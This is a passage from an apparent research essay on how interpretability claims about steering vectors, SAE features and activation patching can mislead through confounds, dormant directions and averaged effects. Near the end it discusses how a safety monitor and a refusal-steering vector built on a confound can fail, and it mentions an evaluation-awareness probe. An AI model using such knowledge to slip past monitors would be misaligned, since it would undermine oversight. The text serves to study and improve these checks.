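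The result for Model C remains ambiguous. The markers explain part of the effect, and the rest could come from bluntness or from something the researcher didn't balance, such as phrases that the rewriting model used in the blunt encyclopaedia paragraphs. To settle this, the researcher would need blunt texts from new sources, preferably written by different people.

### Five stages from detection to use

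Munigety organises checks like these into a five-stage method and tries it on GPT-2 small, in the task of working out which of two people received something:

1. **Probe design:** decide in advance what to look for and what would count as success or failure.
2. **Feature extraction:** find candidate features or directions.
3. **Causal validation:** change the candidates and see whether the output changes as predicted.
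4. **Robustness testing:** repeat the tests with new words, names and sentence structures.
5. **Deployment integration:** measure how often the result would be wrong in practical use, and what the errors would cost.

The causal tests ranked the features differently from the feature search. Among the ten most selective features, those that distinguished a person's role more sharply tended to affect the output less (correlation −0.56). The feature for "Sid" was 321 times as active when Sid was the recipient as when Sid was the giver, but ablating it had one of the smallest effects. Ten features are too few to establish a general rule, but they show the risk of choosing features by contrast alone.

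The robustness tests then showed that a feature can still detect a name while having less effect on whether the model predicts it. Munigety replaced sentences like "When Mary and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to" with ones like "After Mary and Tom arrived at the shop, it was Tom who handed a book to". The features were still strongly active on the right names, but the average effect of ablating them on the model's preference for the right name fell from 0.89 to 0.42. By contrast, one attention head (a component that copies information between tokens) was nearly as important as before.

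Testing with new names revealed an artifact of the original list. None of the ten features was the most active for any new name; three other features were instead. The SAE had learned more general features for names, but the selection method missed them because it used only the 16 names in the dataset.

In the last stage, the features were still perfect detectors with the new sentence structure, although their causal effects had weakened. Munigety estimated that using them to catch errors would reduce costs from $1,000 to $8.96 per 1,000 queries, but the estimate relies on assumed costs and error rates. The demonstration covers only one old model and one simple task.

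### Searching for unsuspected markers

Most of the nine checks require the researcher to suspect a marker first. It is easy to balance "Permalink" after noticing it, but nobody can deliberately balance a pattern they haven't thought of. UNMASK, the August 2026 method from Ravuru and Srivastava, automates the search for text classifiers. For sentence pairs labelled as entailment, contradiction or neither, it worked as follows:

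1. **Propose patterns.** A language model read batches of examples without their labels and suggested 625 surface patterns, such as "the second sentence contains a negation". It wrote each one as a short computer rule that returns true or false for any text.
2. **Check the rules.** Removing duplicates left 395. Another language model checked whether each rule did what its description said, and the first model rewrote those that didn't. This left 301 working rules, and merging those that picked out much the same examples left 172.
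3. **Test them against the data.** The program looked for rules that went with a particular label more often than chance would explain, then repeated the test on separate examples. It kept ten of the strongest, after removing rules that overlapped.
4. **Look for signs of use.** It took examples where a rule pointed to the wrong label and checked whether the classifier chose that label unusually often. All ten rules passed for both BERT and RoBERTa.
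5. **Edit the texts.** GPT-4o removed each pattern with as few changes as possible. The rule itself confirmed that the pattern was gone, and another language model checked that the correct label was still the same. If the classifier then became reliably less confident in the associated label, the program concluded that it had used the pattern.

This confirmed nine rules for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The largest effect came from removing the overlap between sentence pairs that shared more than two words, which lowered the probability of "entailment" by 15 percentage points on average. Removing negations lowered the probability of "contradiction" by 7.9 points.

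The strongest pattern in the data was that the odds of a contradiction were about ten times as high when the first sentence contained a word such as "always" and the second a word such as "never". This pattern was not among the confirmed ones, and Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that neither classifier used it. But it applied to only 1% of contradictions, and the reported average change was still 7.4 points, so there may have been too few examples to confirm the effect.

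UNMASK also found ten strong patterns in each of two sets of film reviews, mostly words such as "stupid" and "excellent". Thirteen of these 20 patterns had enough examples to test on BERT, and none passed. These words are part of how reviewers express an opinion, so they are not really artifacts. After an edit that preserves the opinion, the classifier can still recognise it from the rest of the review.

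The correct label stayed the same in 94 of 100 edits checked. An edit can also change other things about a text, and when several patterns occurred together, the program usually removed them all. The measured effect is therefore closer to a maximum for each pattern than an exact figure.

In the forum example, UNMASK could easily find the rule "the text contains the word Permalink". It can also find patterns in length or formatting, such as the Markdown headings and list lengths it found in a set of preferred and rejected chatbot answers. But it can't find patterns that don't fit into a short rule, such as topic and general writing style. It would probably have found the Reuters tag in Verma's news articles, but not the newswire style that kept the classifier accurate after the tag was gone.

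## What does a confounded intervention still prove?

In model A of the forum example, the vector raised the share of blunt answers from 20% to 60%, although it mostly represented forum pages. The researcher could reply that the vector must have caused the extra blunt answers, because this was an experiment in which the steered and unsteered runs differed only in the vector.

An intervention can still prove a causal effect when the contrast set used to build the vector is confounded. If the researcher tosses a coin to decide which prompts get the vector, differences between the prompts can't explain the result. The experiment then proves that adding this vector, at this layer and strength, makes this model blunter on prompts like these. It doesn't prove that the vector represents bluntness, because the coin decides only which prompts get the vector, not what the vector contains.

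### Randomising a bundle

Social scientists have the same problem when they test how texts affect readers. They can randomly assign whole texts, but usually want to know the effect of one property, such as an attack on a candidate in a political advertisement. Egami, Fong and colleagues (2018), in *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts*, point out that nearly all causal claims about text depend on a simplified representation of it, such as whether it contains an attack. Fong and Grimmer (2021), in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, show that randomly assigning texts is not enough to identify the property's effect, because unmeasured properties could be responsible. Advertisements with attacks might also be longer, for example, or mention crime more often.

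*The Confounder Trap* (2026) separates the effect of changing only one property of a text from the effect of switching to a text with a different label, which may change other things too. Adding the bluntness vector is like switching texts, since every steered run gets both the behaviour and the marker.

Steering doesn't solve this problem for social scientists either. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers steer texts with SAE features and randomly assign them to readers. Steering is rarely "surgical", so it will probably change related properties of the text. These changes are hard to correct for afterwards, because a description of the text detailed enough to include them also reveals whether it was steered.

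If the researcher knows the marker direction, a better experiment is to split the vector into its two parts and toss a separate coin for each. With invented numbers, the shares of blunt answers might be:

| | Without the marker part | With the marker part |
|---|---|---|
| Without the behaviour part | 20% | 58% |
| With the behaviour part | 22% | 60% |

The marker part adds 38 points and the behaviour part adds 2. The original experiment compared only the top left and bottom right cells, so it could not have separated the two effects.

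### From control to representation

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes a successful steering vector as a "control handle". The claim that the model represents the concept is stronger, because it requires the vector to correspond to an internal variable that the model uses to compute its answer. Evidence for this could include the vector working on different kinds of text, affecting only a specific part of the activations, and combining as expected with the model's other computations.

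Showing that a direction both detects and controls a concept helps, and *Representation Without Control* calls this a strictly stronger test than either part alone. But a confounded direction can pass both parts. The bluntness vector separates the two sets of texts and makes the model blunter, and "Permalink" could explain both results.

*Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) reports directions in the outputs of attention heads that detect a concept well but suppress it when added. A researcher who named such a direction after the texts it detects would wrongly expect adding it to promote the concept.

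Successful steering also doesn't show that the vector used is the only one that would work. If adding some direction $n$ never changes the output of the later layers, then steering with $v$ or $v + n$ has exactly the same effect on the model's output, however different the two vectors look. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the usual steering methods don't address whether the control direction is unique.

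The vector that pushed an answer label in the entailment task also worked in a different model. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* describes learning a mapping from Llama's activations to those of a larger Qwen model and using it to transfer the vector. The transferred vector raised Qwen's accuracy from 6.2% to 96.6%, while a random mapping failed. The transfer probably worked because both models have similar directions for the answer labels. Even transfer between models can therefore show that they share something without showing that it is the concept the researcher named.

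### Large effects from meaningless causes

In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) give reasons to doubt that an effect as large as 40 percentage points must come from a meaningful variable. Their experiments used prompts instead of vectors. They had a language model write prompts about things such as tone, ritual or persona, and rejected any that contained words related to the task. They tested 24 prompts, had the language model vary the best five, and repeated this for three rounds.

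In one experiment, the aim was to make models give even or prime numbers as answers to GSM8K maths problems, whatever the correct answer was. The table compares the best unrelated prompts with direct instructions such as "Always pick an even number":

| Model | Even, direct | Even, unrelated | Prime, direct | Prime, unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 70.8% | 75.2% | 13.4% | 14.4% |
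| Llama-3.2-1B | 66.5% | 68.6% | 13.8% | 15.0% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 77.9% | 72.6% | 16.9% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 89.5% | 68.9% | 65.7% | 15.4% |

The unrelated prompts produced a higher share of prime answers only in the two smallest models, by 1 to 4 points, and a much lower share in the largest. They may have had little effect, since their share is about 15% in all four models, which could be how often the answer to a GSM8K problem is prime.

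Other results in the paper are stronger. On OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice science test, Llama chose option A 35% of the time when told to pick the first answer and 82% of the time with the best indirect prompt. For OLMo, the figures were 24% and 74%. These prompts used themes of being first, though, so their meaning was somewhat related to the goal.

The clearest case used gibberish prompts made up mostly of digits, punctuation and unnatural clusters of consonants. With them, the largest Qwen model answered 55% of the GPQA science questions correctly, compared with 41% for the best of seven standard prompting methods. The gibberish prompts kept enough English to specify the answer format, which may account for some of the gain. They were much worse than readable prompts at making the same model choose option A (57% compared with nearly 100%).

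Batorski and colleagues selected the prompts for their effect, so the effect is not evidence of what the prompts mean. Nobody would conclude that the consonants mean "graduate-level science", but inferring meaning from effect is an easier mistake to make with a steering vector, because people can't read a list of numbers and researchers usually name the vector after what they were looking for.

Large effects from steering vectors can also have mundane causes. In the entailment study, a vector raised a DeepSeek model's accuracy to between 94% and 100%. The researchers read individual answers and found that the vector had mainly made the model answer in the required format.

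### Averages that hide opposite effects

An accurate average can misrepresent many of the cases. Suppose a vector makes answers 30 points blunter on 70% of prompts and 20 points less blunt on the other 30%. The average effect is 0.7 × 30 − 0.3 × 20 = 15 points blunter, which is correct for the whole collection but has the wrong sign for 30% of the prompts.

The online note *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* describes two real cases. In the first, an SAE feature seemed important when a model identified which of two people received something, but it mattered only in sentences that named the giver first. In the second, increasing the strength of a steering vector for belief in gun rights smoothly raised the average response, but the vector had the opposite effect on a significant fraction of the questions.

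The way a confounded vector's effect varies between prompts can be a clue to what it represents. If a vector that seems to control bluntness actually represents forum pages, its effect should depend on how people on forums respond to each kind of message. It might make answers to technical questions blunter and answers to someone grieving warmer, whereas a vector for bluntness should make both blunter.

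The note recommends reporting the variance alongside the average and suggests measuring how much of the variation a suspected factor explains. It warns against trying one factor after another until something fits, because with enough ways to divide the prompts, some subgroup will differ by chance. The researcher should therefore choose the subgroups in advance or check them on new prompts.

### Patching a pathway that the model doesn't use

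An intervention can also produce the expected answer through a part of the model that is normally inactive. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed this with activation patching, in which researchers run a model on one prompt but copy in an activation from another. The paper studied a version that copies only the activation's position along one direction.

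Their toy network takes a number $x$, computes three hidden numbers $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second plus the third. The output is therefore always $x$. The first hidden number has no effect on the output, and the second is always zero, so the third carries the signal.

Suppose the input is 1, and we patch in information from a run with input 5. The hidden numbers are (1, 0, 1) in the first run and (5, 0, 5) in the second. We patch along the direction in which the first two numbers increase equally. Their sum is 1 in the first run and 5 in the second, so the patch adds 2 to each and gives (3, 2, 1). The output is now 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the input had been 5.

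The difference between the runs came from the first number, which can't affect the output. The effect came from the second, which never varies in ordinary use and which Makelov and colleagues call a dormant direction. Someone who saw only the output would wrongly conclude that the direction used in the intervention carries the input.

They then looked for the same thing in GPT-2 small, on the task about who received something. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a direction until patching along it has the desired effect on the output. They applied DAS to an MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token separately, and to the model's main activation after the same layer. Earlier research had found that this MLP contributed little to the task. The table shows how far each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A figure above 100% means the preference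 reversed on average.

| What they patched | In the MLP | In the main activation |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, most of the effect disappeared when the patch left out the part of the direction that can't affect the output. Patching the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the right answer. In the main activation, patching the full direction, the reduced direction or the whole activation had similar effects, which suggests that the model uses that direction. DAS also found a direction with a stronger effect than the original after the MLP's weights were replaced with random numbers, so success in the MLP is weak evidence of what the model has learned.

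### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed DAS, dispute this interpretation in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They reject the word "illusion" and regard such directions as reflecting how networks spread information over many numbers. They argue that a genuine direction can also have a large disconnected part, because a network's activations can vary in ways that later layers don't use.

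Wu and colleagues' example is the third number in the toy network, which does carry the signal. They calculate that removing its disconnected part leaves only 20% of the effect, so the output is 1.8 instead of 5. They get this result only because they patch with a shortened direction. With a full-length direction, which Makelov and colleagues' definition of a patch uses, the whole effect remains. But the illusory direction also keeps its whole effect at full length, because the output is a single number and every direction that affects it has the same connected part. So Wu and colleagues are right that the test can't identify the genuine direction in this network, though it may still work in larger ones.

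They also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak, since patching the MLP direction changed only 4.2% of the model's predictions, compared with 74.8% for the direction in the main activation. Makelov and colleagues respond in the original paper that several components often share a task, so one that shifts the preference by about half is significant. On average, the model favours the right name by about 33 to 1, and a reduction of 46.7% would bring this down to roughly 6 to 1, which is a real change even though the model would still usually predict the right name.

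The two groups mostly agree on the measurements but disagree about what would make an explanation true. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and got 4% in the MLP and 70% in the main activation. Makelov and colleagues admit that they have no definition of a true explanation, and that the MLP could contain two meaningful signals that normally cancel out. They find this unlikely because it would have to happen in every MLP between the components that communicate.

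### How often this happens

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their natural range, where they could activate hidden pathways. To measure this, Liu and Chen planted such pathways in four models with up to 7 billion parameters (*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, 2026). The pathways were inactive on every benchmark prompt, so the models' answers didn't change, but an intervention could activate them.

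When DAS searched for a direction that switched "he" and "she", 81–100% of its successes depended mainly on the planted pathways, as long as those pathways involved neurons leaving their usual range. A search scored only on the right answer will therefore often use a shortcut if one exists. In GPT-2, penalising unusual activity in later layers reduced the share of successes that relied mainly on the planted pathways to under 5%.

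In unmodified models, standard interventions, including ones based on mean differences, rarely showed this problem. Liu and Chen restricted the activations of later neurons to the range seen in natural runs with the same answer, then checked whether the effect survived. At most 0.8% of successful interventions relied heavily on activity outside that range. Suspicious cases were more common when they prevented DAS from using the direction it would normally find. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of the remaining successes on a grammar task relied on unusual activity, though Liu and Chen call these only candidates.

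In models with planted pathways, the check caught 80–94% of the wrong successes when individual neurons left their normal range, but at most 2.6% when only the combination of neurons was unusual. Even so, a dormant pathway is probably a smaller worry for the bluntness vector than the page chrome in its contrast set, because the researcher computed the vector as an average rather than searching for one that worked.

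### Is only the name wrong?

An objection like Wu and colleagues' also applies to the forum example. If a model infers that it is continuing a forum page and writes more bluntly as a result, this inference is part of how it produces bluntness. The inference happens whenever the model reads forum text, so it is a mechanism by the definition used here. On this view, the researcher found a real mechanism but misnamed it.

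This is a good defence of the discovery. But the name also tells people what to expect in cases that nobody has tested, and different names lead to different expectations. The bluntness direction could represent the word "Permalink", forum pages in general, or bluntness. The table shows how strongly each kind of text should activate it:

| Text | If it represents "Permalink" | If it represents forum pages | If it represents bluntness |
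|---|---|---|---|
| Polite forum post with its buttons | High | High | Low |
| Polite forum post without its buttons | Low | High | Low |
| Blunt email | Low | Low | High |
| Polite encyclopaedia paragraph with "Permalink" added | High | Slightly raised | Low |

The original contrast set contains none of these texts, only blunt forum posts with buttons and polite encyclopaedia paragraphs without them. All three names fit that set equally well. A few hundred blunt emails could show whether "bluntness" is the right name.

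Another test is to ablate the direction, which should make the model less blunt in an ordinary chat if the direction represents bluntness. If it represents forum pages instead, ablation should have little effect there, unless the model treats the chat as a forum. The entailment vector failed a comparable test because it made the model give wrong answers where it had been giving right ones.

A direction could represent bluntness only within forum text, just as the SAE feature mattered only when the giver came first. "Makes the model blunter on forum pages" would then be accurate, though narrower than the researcher hoped.

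How much the mistake matters depends on the claim. Liu and Chen note that activity outside the natural range may be acceptable if someone claims only that a direction is enough to control a behaviour. By the same reasoning, a confounded vector is fine for someone who only wants blunter answers to a fixed set of prompts and has tested it on them, but not for someone who wants to know why the model is blunt or plans to use the vector elsewhere.

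### The cost of relying on a marker

Suppose a company uses the bluntness direction to detect hostile messages to its chatbot, but the direction mainly tracks the word "Permalink". The monitor looks perfect on the original texts because "Permalink" appears in every blunt text and in none of the polite ones. Only 1% of messages to the chatbot are hostile, and "Permalink" appears in 2% of hostile and non-hostile messages alike, because people paste text from web pages.

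The monitor flags 200 messages, but 198 are false alarms, and it misses 98 of the 100 hostile messages. Choosing 200 messages at random would work equally well on average. These numbers are invented, but Devbunova's standard probe for evaluation awareness made both kinds of error on real data, missing tests written as conversation and flagging chat messages rewritten as exam questions.

Using the vector as a control has similar problems. If the company subtracts it to make the chatbot more polite, the change may do little in conversations that don't resemble a forum. When a user asks for help with a forum post, it could make the answer worse by pushing the model away from forum-style text.

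Ordinary checks for side effects may not reveal the fault. In the entailment study, the researchers point out that a push towards the answer "contradiction" doesn't visibly harm performance on trivia questions, because "contradiction" is never a possible answer there. They raise the same concern about a vector meant to prevent harmful answers, which might only make words of refusal more likely. The model could then still produce the harmful content in a situation where the push towards refusal no longer works.
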